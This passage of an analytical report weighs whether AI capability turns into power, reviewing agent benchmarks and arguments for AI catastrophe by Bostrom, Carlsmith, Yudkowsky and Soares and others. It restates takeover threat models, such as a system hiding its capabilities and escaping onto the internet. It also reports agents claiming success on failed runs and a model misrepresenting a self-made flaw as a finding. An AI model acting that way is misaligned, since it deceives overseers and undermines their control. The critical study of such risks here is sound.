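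Epoch AI has tested those models on its own work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing a chart or planning a study (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, the context that a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. In October the highest scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure because a supervisor would have sent back every task. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs could produce no answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing.

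A month later the researchers added the two models at the top of Epoch's capability index. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither met the standard for employees. The test is strict in one respect, since it doesn't give the models the comments on a first draft and second chance that a new employee would get. It also covers only one small research organisation. Still, it applies the criteria of people who would have to use the result, as few benchmarks do. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks. They selected fields where advanced AI should matter most, but deliberately left out government.

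All these tests begin after somebody else has done much of the work. A freelance illustrator has to find clients, persuade them, agree on a price, find out what they want and make sure they pay. In the Remote Labor Index, a client had already written the brief and a human had shown that the project was feasible. GDPval's experts put together the instructions and files, and when OpenAI shortened the instructions so that the model had to work out more, GPT-5 did worse.

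Directing others takes different abilities, especially noticing what people are *not* doing. A manager has to notice that a worker has been late 17 times, because no error message will appear. Managers also depend on honest reports, and AI agents are bad at giving them. *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, from the software company Zapier, covers a test of office routines that run across several programs. It mentions an analysis of failed runs, which found that the agent declared success anyway in 72% of the failures by a Claude Opus model, 84% of those by GPT-5.4 and 91% of those by a Gemini model.

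Trusting an agent with a budget depends more on its worst decisions than on its average performance. An owner can discard a bad report and lose only an hour, but may not discover a bad spending decision until the money is gone. An agent can therefore do most commissioned tasks well enough to be useful and still be far from reliable enough to manage a budget.

### Do better models make better managers?

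On the whole, AI systems can organise people, use incentives and run enterprises. Claudius went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks, and average balances in the vending simulation more than doubled between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In Project Deal, the stronger agents got better prices. But when Epoch's senior researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks to AI in February 2026, it failed at all of them. By October, Epoch had removed one simple kind of chart from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and had partly automated that step.

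The newest long-duration results point the same way. ORGWorld puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their duties change and they must follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Models that differ modestly on general benchmarks can evidently differ greatly over a whole day, when one uncorrected mistake can spoil the work that follows.

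AI systems are improving most slowly at resisting pressure from other people. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, greater general capability may not fix the problem, because the weakness lies in what the model tends to do rather than in what it can work out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could have explained why a shop shouldn't give away its stock. Judging by Opus 4.6, a newer model with different instructions can stop being so nice, but it may also become less honest.

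No one has published an experiment that shows how much of this comes from the model. Project Vend changed the models, tools, rules and number of agents at about the same time, and its customers changed too. Andon Market runs on a model from February 2026 that is well behind Anthropic's best, and its location and stock would be difficult for any manager. A fair test would give several models and a few human shopkeepers similar premises, the same budget and the same hostile customers.

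### Untested kinds of power

Each of these agents received its position from a sponsor who wanted the experiment to happen. None of them had to compete for money, staff or premises, so the tests provide little evidence about how an agent might acquire a position. The AI Village fundraiser comes closest, but the money it raised, about $2,000, went to someone else.

The experiments also tell us little about punishment. People use threats and fines as well as wages, but Luna could only recommend a dismissal, and no ethics board would approve a test in which an agent blackmails strangers. Alliances in the tests last for one game or one sale, whereas a political party or a business partnership has to survive years of disappointments. The largest staff in any of these experiments would fit around a table, but an organisation of ten thousand people needs layers of managers who pass on orders they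 didn't write. In the only AI hierarchy that anyone has described closely, Seymour Cash managed Claudius and mostly repeated its mistakes.

The hardest gap in the evidence to fill is whether an AI agent can keep its authority when people challenge it. When staff at Anthropic installed a false chief executive, the project's overseers took back control and restored the real one. At Andon Market, the workers follow instructions from Luna that seem sensible, and a company backs the rest. Nobody has yet seen what employees, suppliers or a court would do if an agent gave an order that its owner had not approved and that they did not want to obey.

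## How do arguments for catastrophic AI risk get from capability to power?

The shop agents began with a budget and people to carry out their instructions. The best-known arguments for catastrophe assume a very capable system that may have neither, and conclude that it would gain a position strong enough to overpower humanity.

Arguments for catastrophic AI risk often state the step from capability to power in very few words. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes one in which AI systems become "highly competent, and so gain the power to achieve their goals". In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace summarises the case before criticising it. In her summary, AI systems would find power easier to get than people do because they would be far more intelligent. The strength of this reason depends on what "intelligent" means. In the numbered arguments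 below, italics mark the step from capability to power.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Nick Bostrom wrote in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that if we learned a machine had an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could achieve, and it might only be good at IQ tests. He instead listed six tasks that would matter to a system trying to take control of the world, and called great skill at any of them a "superpower". The first two columns of the table follow his list, and the third adds what a system with each skill would still need from outside.

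| Superpower | Use | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving its own abilities | Computing power |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals against opposition | Some way to carry out the plan |
| Social manipulation | Recruiting helpers, persuading its guards | People who will listen |
| Hacking | Stealing money and computing power | A connection, and flaws to exploit |
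| Technology research | Creating weapons or surveillance | Materials, and someone or something to build them |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to buy influence | Customers, and a way to hold the money |

By Bostrom's definition, a system has a superpower in research or economic productivity only if its capabilities substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. A model that outperformed every living economist would not qualify. A superpower in economic productivity comes close to being power itself, because it is hard to see how a system could out-produce the rest of the world without already controlling much of it.

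One superpower may lead to the others. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on this chapter, gives the example of an AI system that uses its skill at AI research to build its own social skills. With that addition, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers build a system that is better than they are at designing AI.
2. The system improves itself until it has every other cognitive skill, including persuasion and strategy.
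3. *A system that far exceeds everyone else in these skills can get the money, computers and human help that it lacks.*
4. Its final goal could be almost anything, and almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from interfering.
5. It therefore probably takes control and uses the world for its own ends, which could mean human extinction.

Premise 2 leads from a narrow skill to general capability, and premise 3 from general capability to power. Bostrom illustrates premise 3 with a story in which the system hides how capable it has become, talks or hacks its way onto the internet, earns money and finds human helpers, and acts openly only once its own technology makes it safe to do so. He thinks one compliant helper would probably be enough for the hidden phase. He also warns readers not to dwell on the details, because a superintelligence could probably find a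 better plan than any people can think of. That makes the premise hard to test, since defenders can answer a flaw in one plan by saying the system would have chosen another.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's central argument, states the premise more strongly. In its version, the system has "the cognitive and physical means" to bring any resources on earth under its control. Cognitive means might come from self-improvement alone, but physical means are part of a system's position.

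A separate difficulty for premise 2 is that a system needs people to check whether it has become better at persuading them, whereas it can check its progress at chess by playing a million games against itself overnight. Hackenburg and colleagues needed tens of thousands of real conversations for their persuasion training, and a system in hiding could hardly run trials on that scale. But the models that beat elite debaters got much of their skill from ordinary training on text, so practice on people may be less necessary than it seems.

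*Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom also compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be the right comparison.

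### Carlsmith's definition

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wanted an argument that did not depend on superintelligence or on sudden self-improvement. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what gaining power would do for them, and *outperform the best humans at tasks that grant significant power in today's world*.
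2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. *Some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.*
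6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each claim a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, so the probability of all six is the product:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Changing the fifth number shows how much the second step in italics matters. If the other five numbers stayed the same, giving claim 5 a probability of 100% would raise the original total to 13%, and giving it 10% would lower the total to 1.3%.

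The first step in italics is part of Carlsmith's definition of "advanced" capabilities, which a system has if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power when done well, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion or political strategy. This definition has a clear advantage over "AGI" or "superintelligence" because it picks out the abilities that would make power-seeking worth worrying about, and so excludes a chess program.

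The word "grant" is a problem because the definition doesn't specify who receives the power. A general with an excellent plan gains power from it because he commands an army, while someone who puts the same plan in an anonymous letter gains nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture did not bring the model a budget or new permissions, and any prestige went to OpenAI and to mathematicians.

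If "grant" means that the task usually brings power to people who do it well, researchers can check whether a system has advanced capabilities by comparing its work with the work of those people, but this leaves open whether the system itself would gain power. If "grant" means that the task would bring power to the AI system, any system that meets the definition would gain power by doing the task, but a benchmark can't show that a system meets the definition.

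Carlsmith seems to intend something like the first reading. He says he deliberately included systems that might not be very threatening, and he gives claim 5 a probability of only 40%. He also admits that the kinds of performance that bring power can change dramatically as society and technology change. AI could itself cause such a change, for example by giving every party in a dispute the same excellent strategic advice, so that good strategy would no longer be an advantage.

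### Everything that separates people from mice

In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use "intelligence" very broadly, to mean everything that separates human brains from mouse brains. This includes what lets an orator move a crowd to tears and a soldier aim a rifle. They accept that charismatic politicians and pop stars often do better than clever scientists, but they count charisma as part of intelligence because it "isn't a substance produced by your kidneys".

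Their argument can be put in five steps:

1. Intelligence is everything that human brains can do and mouse brains cannot.
2. Developers are on course to build machines with far more of it than people have.
3. *Such a machine could get whatever else it needed and defeat humanity in a conflict.*
4. Developers who use anything like current methods cannot control what the machine will want.
5. So if anyone builds such a machine with these methods, everyone dies.

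*The Power of Intelligence*, an earlier essay by Yudkowsky from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, extends this to guns and money. He objects when people say that intelligence is no match for a gun, because human intelligence produced guns, and he makes the same point about money. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which has the same title as his later book, similarly claims that human brains are responsible for complex social organisation as well as technology.

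The broad definition of intelligence is a good answer to anyone who pictures a superintelligence as bookish and socially awkward. However, it covers only mental abilities, and Yudkowsky and Soares's examples depend on more than those. One example is the power to walk on the moon. The Apollo programme relied on some 400,000 workers, money from Congress and mathematics that took centuries to develop. An AI system trained on human writing starts with much of that mathematics but not the money.

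To conclude from the need for brains in every invention that more intelligence brings more power, one has to show that a shortage of brainpower is what mostly holds people back. Every inventor also needed oxygen, but nobody expects twice as much oxygen to produce twice as many inventions. Bostrom makes this stronger claim in his essay, calling human brainpower arguably the chief factor limiting the rate at which civilisation develops. If he is right, a large increase in brainpower would have enormous effects. But a single newcomer may be held back mainly by a lack of money or allies, even if brainpower is what limits civilisation as a whole.

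### Three meanings of "power"

The word "power" can change its meaning too. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, looked for the argument that most of the others share and called it the "Ur-argument":

1. It is possible to build AI systems that are smarter than humans and have goals.
2. *Such systems would be extremely effective at pursuing their goals.*
3. They would be under natural pressure to pursue power at people's expense, unless safeguards or harmless goals prevented it.
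4. By default, the safeguards will be missing and the goals will not be harmless.
5. People will want to build such systems despite the risks.
6. *Once the systems exist, it will be extraordinarily difficult to stop them from gaining power.*
7. So humanity will suffer an existential catastrophe.

The third premise usually rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things help with almost any goal, such as staying in operation or having more resources. Levinstein and Rushing ask which of three kinds of power this idea supports. *Resource control* is command over things that matter to people, including other people's decisions. The US president has a great deal of it. *Goal-robust power* is being well placed to reach one particular goal even if circumstances change. If two people take a bus to the airport, the one with money for a taxi has more of this power, because she can still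 get there if the bus breaks down. *Goal-agnostic power* is being able to reach many different goals, which is close to what Turner and colleagues measured with POWER.

The option that brings an agent the most power or resources is often not the best one for its own goals. Being president gives someone control over many resources, but it gets in the way of playing professional baseball. A mathematician who cares most about her theorems would cross the street for $10 million, but she might not give up years of research to earn it. Levinstein and Rushing also imagine an AI system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π. It could seize the world's chip factories, or it could decide that its calculations are safer if a healthy economy keeps making and improving chips, which would give it a reason to leave the economy alone.

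If "power" means goal-robust power throughout the Ur-argument, the part of the third premise about seeking power is very plausible, because any competent planner prepares for setbacks. But the conclusion doesn't follow, since a system might prepare by keeping a backup copy and some money in reserve, which would take little from people. If "power" means resource control throughout, the conclusion comes much closer to following, but the third premise is doubtful because not every goal requires a system to take what people need. The argument looks strongest when a reader uses the first meaning to accept the third premise and the second to draw the conclusion.

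Levinstein and Rushing still put the chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25%. A system might well try to take over if it regarded people as a threat to its survival, or if it needed huge amounts of some material that people also need. They add that the system's plans would depend on what it starts with besides its mind, such as internet access, money or a body. A system without a body, for example, might prefer to keep people around to trade with.

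Many philosophers have focused on whether AI systems would seek power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review an argument that they are likely to, given certain assumptions. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the argument needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, which none of the leading defences establishes. Seeking power does not guarantee getting it, so *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists as a separate premise that a system with superhuman capabilities that values power as a means would pose catastrophic risks. The argument would need this premise even if everyone agreed about what AI systems will want.

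### Stalin and the physicists

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, was once asked to define intelligence and called it the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

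The alternative is to define intelligence as something like skill with abstract concepts. The link between intelligence and power is then no longer true by definition, but it is weak. Patel says that the people with the most of this skill, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

The example of Stalin counts against Patel's definition, but not against every definition of intelligence in terms of goals. Legg and Hutter's formula puts each agent into the same environments and averages the results. Stalin achieved his goals from one position, at the head of the Soviet Communist Party. Across a thousand other situations, such as being a shipwrecked sailor or a junior accountant, he might do no better than many people nobody has heard of. Whether a definition makes intelligence the same as power depends on whether it treats an agent's office as part of the agent or part of the environment.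 Legg and Hutter's formula treats it as part of the environment, so we can't infer from a high score which office the agent will hold.

Patel goes too far on the other side of his dilemma when he suggests that extreme power may correlate even less with abstract intelligence than with height. Adams and colleagues studied Swedish men and found that cognitive ability predicted who became a chief executive considerably better than height did. No comparable study exists of people with power on Stalin's scale, because there have been very few of them, but ability did help at the levels of power that researchers have been able to study.

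Patel also points out that developers train AI systems to do particular jobs of economic value, such as writing software, and he thinks skill at such jobs does not correlate strongly with power. He allows that a digital mind could have Trump's skills and drives, but says that training a model to write code does not select for them. This is a good reason not to treat a better coding score as a sign of growing political skill. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom, because two of his six superpowers, hacking and the design of better AI, consist largely of writing code. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards a model for pleasing the person it is talking to. That skill is closer to a politician's, but Claudius had so much of it that it could not refuse requests for discounts.

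### Substituting one meaning throughout

An argument *equivocates* if one of its words changes meaning along the way. "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark" goes wrong because "light" refers first to weight and then to colour. The way to check is to replace the word with a single phrase everywhere and see whether the premises are still believable and still lead to the conclusion. A very simple argument for AI risk shows how this works:

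1. Developers will build AI systems that are more intelligent than people.
2. *More intelligent beings gain power over less intelligent ones.*
3. So AI systems will gain power over people.

If "intelligent" means good at abstract reasoning, the first premise is easy to believe, but the second is poorly supported. If it means successful at achieving goals, the second premise is nearly true by definition, but the first predicts that developers will build systems that are better than people at achieving goals, which is most of what the argument was supposed to prove. A reader who switches from the first meaning to the second between premises will find both premises obvious, but together they don't prove the conclusion.

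A third, intermediate meaning covers every cognitive skill, including social skills, but nothing outside the mind. Both premises are then substantive, and neither is obviously true. The table applies all three meanings to the published arguments.

| Argument | Abstract reasoning | All cognitive skills | Success at achieving goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Reasoning alone may not bring helpers or money | Consistent, but the step to power needs evidence | The step is trivial, and building such a system is the hard part to believe |
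| Carlsmith | Leaves out persuasion, which is on his list | Consistent, but "grant" needs evidence | He rules this meaning out |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | They reject this meaning | Consistent, but the step to power needs evidence | The moon landing fits this meaning best |
| Ur-argument | Premise 2 is doubtful | Premises 2 and 6 both need evidence | Premise 2 is trivial, and premise 1 assumes too much |

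Carlsmith is the most careful about this. In a footnote he says that by "more intelligent" he means only better at things like planning, learning and communicating, not better at "achieving objectives", and that he will seldom use the word. Patel's dilemma therefore doesn't apply to his argument. Yudkowsky and Soares also define their terms and mostly keep to their definitions.

Bostrom faced this charge years before Patel's essay. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 post, finds three meanings of intelligence in his book: the ability to do most of what human minds can do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at planning and prediction. It argues that Bostrom needs both a rapid rise to superintelligence and the six superpowers, but that neither of the first two meanings makes both likely. Under the first, all six superpowers are highly likely, but a rapid rise is highly unlikely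 because there may be no single quantity for the system to increase. Under the second, the rapid rise is likely but the superpowers are unlikely.

This objection finds a gap in Bostrom's argument, but he could fill it. As one reader replied to the post, a system could improve several abilities at once, so intelligence need not be a single quantity. The abilities would, however, have to help one another or respond to the same sort of engineering. The general factor in benchmark scores is weak evidence that they do, since developers' resources can produce the same pattern. Even if Bostrom used the first meaning throughout, the superpowers would still be skills, and he would still need premise 3 to get from those skills to resources.

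The most formal test of this kind is *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. It reduces the standard argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon argue that the first premise requires *general* intelligence, like a human's but greater, and the second requires *instrumental* intelligence, which is the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal.

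Müller and Cannon then try each meaning in both places. A generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals, as people do, so it might give up an absurd or murderous one. A purely instrumental system might never look beyond its task, just as a Go program deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that being switched off would make it lose the game, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could work all that out would not also ask whether winning at Go matters so much. They conclude that no single meaning makes the argument sound.

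The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A system that wants to make as many paperclips as possible might consider whether to protect ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, because it has no other standard. Keeping the old goal would nearly always lead to more, so the system would not change its mind however deeply it reflected, except in unusual cases, such as when a stronger system offers it a huge number of paperclips to switch.

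Häggström has the stronger argument in this exchange, at least for systems with one fixed goal, though real AI systems may not have one. But the dispute is about goals, and the step from capability to power is barely examined. That step is in the second half of Müller and Cannon's first premise, "and it would be out of human control". They don't challenge it, and they offer little support for it beyond saying that entities more intelligent than humans are hard to control. If "more intelligent" means "better at achieving their goals", this is close to a truism. If it means "having greater cognitive skill", it is an empirical claim with many small counterexamples, since ministers direct scientists and boards dismiss brilliant chief executives. These examples all involve differences within the human range, so they don't refute the claim for much larger differences.

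### Charisma and consent

If "intelligence" includes every cognitive skill, the example of physicists who lack political power is a weak objection. A physicist who can't win an election lacks certain skills, and an AI system could learn them. One reader, commenting on Patel's essay, imagines a system with a great physicist's understanding of nature and Trump's feeling for people, running in thousands of cooperating copies. No human combines the two to that degree, so history is a poor guide to what such a system could do. The persuasion trials support part of this reply, at least for typed conversation.

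Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government as legitimate, and the government gives him authority. An identical twin with the same charm and instincts would have the same cognitive skill but could not order a single soldier to move. He would have almost none of Trump's power, because that power depends on what other people accept.

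Money has the same property. Yudkowsky writes in his essay that money exists for people, and not for mice or wasps, "because we go on believing in it". He means this as evidence that minds create power, but the power of money depends on other people continuing to believe in it, and they can stop. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about a trading program that gathered trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close its stock markets for good and make people sign for their shares on paper rather than let a single trader become that dominant.

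The rejoinder has limits. Authority depends on consent, but people can be talked into consenting. An AI system may also not need its own authority if it can work through somebody who has it, as Henry VI's councillors did. Soldiers could obey orders in the king's name without accepting the councillors' right to rule. Some of Bostrom's routes, such as theft or the use of a weapon that nobody else understands, don't require consent.

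The rejoinder is strong against arguments that go straight from social skill to office, wealth or command, but much weaker against those that rely on theft, hidden influence or new technology. Those routes depend instead on whether people detect the system in time and how much it can build or do without their help.

### What each argument still has to show

If "intelligence" means cognitive skill of every kind and "power" means control over things that matter to people, none of the four arguments equivocates, but all are incomplete. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step on the path to catastrophe does not automatically support the other steps, and each of the four arguments is missing different evidence.

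| Argument | Empirical premise it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Skill at designing AI can be converted into social and strategic skill, and then into resources, before anyone intervenes | Systems that excel at AI research stay poor at dealing with people unless they get long practice |
| Carlsmith | Excelling at the listed tasks brings power to the AI system and not only to its owner | Owners keep the gains, and can still withdraw access, as systems improve |
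| Yudkowsky and Soares | A large enough lead in cognitive skill makes up for a lack of money, allies and consent | Much more capable systems get no further than weaker ones wherever other people must agree |
| Ur-argument | For the goals that AI systems will really have, the most reliable plans involve taking control of resources that people need | Capable agents with long-term goals mostly trade or keep modest reserves |

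Carlsmith's premise is the easiest to investigate now, because it concerns tasks that AI systems already do in companies. Researchers could follow agents as newer models replace older ones, and record which permissions each agent gains, who decides on them and how often anyone revokes them. If better performance regularly led to wider permissions that nobody reviewed, the word "grant" would be literally accurate, because people would be giving the agents their power.

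Yudkowsky and Soares's premise is the hardest to test because it concerns a larger lead than any existing system has. They could fairly say that the failures of weaker systems are no evidence about a much stronger one. But then the successes of weaker systems, including the wins over debaters, are weak evidence too. The remaining evidence is mostly the comparison between humans and other animals, and even among animals, greater intelligence has not always brought control. Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

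## How much of power depends on things outside the AI system?

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe mostly assume that a capable enough system would get any money, allies or permissions it lacked for itself. Other writers doubt this. They accept that AI capabilities will keep growing, but expect laws, budgets, habits and physical processes to determine how much AI achieves, and how soon.

### From a better model to a changed world

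*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight Columbia essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known statement of this view. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Like Vinding, they credit human power to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than to better brains, and they count AI among the tools. They see no useful sense in which an AI system would be more intelligent than people with AI to help them.

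Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages between a new method and its effect on society. Researchers develop the method, such as the large language model (*invention*). Companies turn it into products (*innovation*), and people and firms start using them (*adoption*). Use then spreads more widely (*diffusion*), which may require new laws or changes to workplaces. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because letting them learn from crashes would kill people.

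The last stage can take decades, as it did with electricity. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had hardly raised productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, retrained their workers and gave them more freedom in how they did their jobs.

In the usual argument for AI catastrophe, capability leads to power, and power leads to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence mostly hope to prevent loss of control by making sure that a powerful system has good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from getting much power. They think organisations already do this by granting access in stages. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible robbed a shop, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

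This argument is convincing for systems that make obvious mistakes, but less so for one that behaves well in tests and badly later. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. They also leave out military AI, so their conclusions don't cover the organisations with the most weapons.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). He objects that they look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace. A hospital may take years to approve a prediction tool, but its doctors can already ask a chatbot about a case. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In his scenario, the project's earlier *AI 2027*, AI rapidly speeds up its own development. This requires only three groups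 to adopt AI quickly: AI developers, governments and armed forces. Developers face little regulation and know their own systems well. He argues that once they had superintelligence, they could use it to remove other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

He is also impatient with the claim that intelligence is too ill-defined to compare. He recommends a half-serious 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and others, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Length, weight and volume can give different rankings, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. This is a good reply to the objection about measurement, but a weaker one when comparing AI with people who have AI, because the question there is whether the people still contribute anything. In chess they hardly do, as Narayanan and Kapoor admit.

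Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Alexander in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They argue that deployment is not diffusion, because millions of people can have access to a capability without using it for anything important. Surveys of AI use among doctors count those who use it to transcribe their notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT got its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users tried one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the main limits on self-improving AI lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In a footnote, they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

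Both sides are partly right about adoption because they are measuring different things. The average doctor's habits are a good guide to how soon AI will change medicine, but not to what happens inside three AI companies. A different weakness in Alexander's scenario is that he goes from better AI research to influence over bureaucracies in a single sentence. The other arguments for catastrophe also include little evidence for this step from capability to power.

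### Accounts, offices and passwords

Some writers compare this kind of external power to holding a key. A bank pays out to whoever can log in to the account, and an army obeys whoever holds the right office. The holder, such as an heir to a throne, needs no particular skill because other people have built the systems that grant the power. Intelligence, by contrast, helps people get access that nobody meant to give them, as when a hacker finds a flaw in a program or a confidence trickster talks his way into a house.

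Some passwords can't be worked out by reasoning alone. A random 128-bit password has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a trillion of them every second would need about ten billion billion years to go through them all. A more intelligent guesser would do no better, because a random string has no pattern to find. But the person who knows the password might be tricked into typing it into a fake website.

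Existing power also makes it easier to get more. Suppose one investor starts with $1 million and earns 5% a year, while a much better one starts with $1,000 and earns 50%. The second overtakes the first when

$$1{,}000 \times 1.5^{\,n} = 1{,}000{,}000 \times 1.05^{\,n}, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln(1.5/1.05)} \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

The better investor does win, provided that nobody copies the method or closes the account for 19 years.

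The standard reply is that a system able to persuade, earn or invent could get whatever access it lacked. Persuasion is the most direct way, because the system only needs to fool someone who already has access. Many organisations require two people to approve a large payment because they know some employees will be fooled. If a system could fool one employee in ten, and the two decided independently, it would succeed once in a hundred attempts. If it tried a thousand companies, it would succeed at about ten and fail at about 990, and some of those 990 would warn the others.

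It looks more plausible than it did a year ago that an AI system could earn money. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of a forecasting company whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a website where people bet on future events. Another founder's system was beating the stock market by 25%. The accounts and the money belonged to the founders, so neither system gained control of them. Such returns can't last. Another seven months at the same rate would turn the $2 million into $114 billion, which other gamblers would have to lose. A forecaster makes money only by being more accurate than the other traders, who can buy the same AI.

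A new technology could make existing controls on access irrelevant, as artillery did with the keys to a castle, but somebody has to build and test it first.

### Experiments, factories and rivers

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who led the writing of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks that developers will probably build machines more intelligent than people within a decade. He still doubts that such a machine could conquer the world. In his 2026 essay *2023*, Ball defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data. He asks the reader to imagine a baby who will grow up to have an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece. He doubts that this person would invent all of modern science, because most of it had to come from experiments, which take time and money however clever the experimenter is.

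Ball's second example is a dry planet that is about to get rain. He argues that nobody could work out exactly where its rivers will be in fifty years any faster than by waiting to see. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* when no calculation can reach its result sooner than the process itself. Much useful knowledge is also hidden. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker, has secrets that Taiwanese law forbids anyone to publish, and other knowledge that no single employee has in full.

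An AI system would need capital, secret knowledge and predictions about complex systems to take over the world, and it would have to get past human oversight many times. Ball thinks a system that wanted to do this would fail even if nobody had built safeguards specifically against AI. He does expect people to misuse AI, perhaps catastrophically. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, also points out that people supply the electricity, spare parts and repairs that computers need.

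Even a system with unlimited computing power would face hard limits on prediction. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) points out that any superintelligence would still have to obey the laws of physics. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the useful forecast by only about twenty days, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Another thousandfold improvement adds only about twenty more.

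In a discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, one reader answered that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. A pilot can't forecast every gust of wind but lands the plane by correcting for each one. Similarly, someone who wanted a river in a particular valley on Ball's planet could dig a channel instead of calculating where the water would go. But digging takes machinery, so this answer shifts the difficulty from knowledge to physical resources.

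Ball's critics also say he overestimates how capable a hostile AI system would have to be to take over. It would only have to be better than the people trying to stop it, not omniscient or omnipotent. Humans are neither omniscient nor omnipotent, yet they have built enough nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity. Ball also judges the takeover by today's conditions. If AI systems came to run laboratories, factories and parts of the armed forces, people would already have given them much of what he says they would lack in a takeover.

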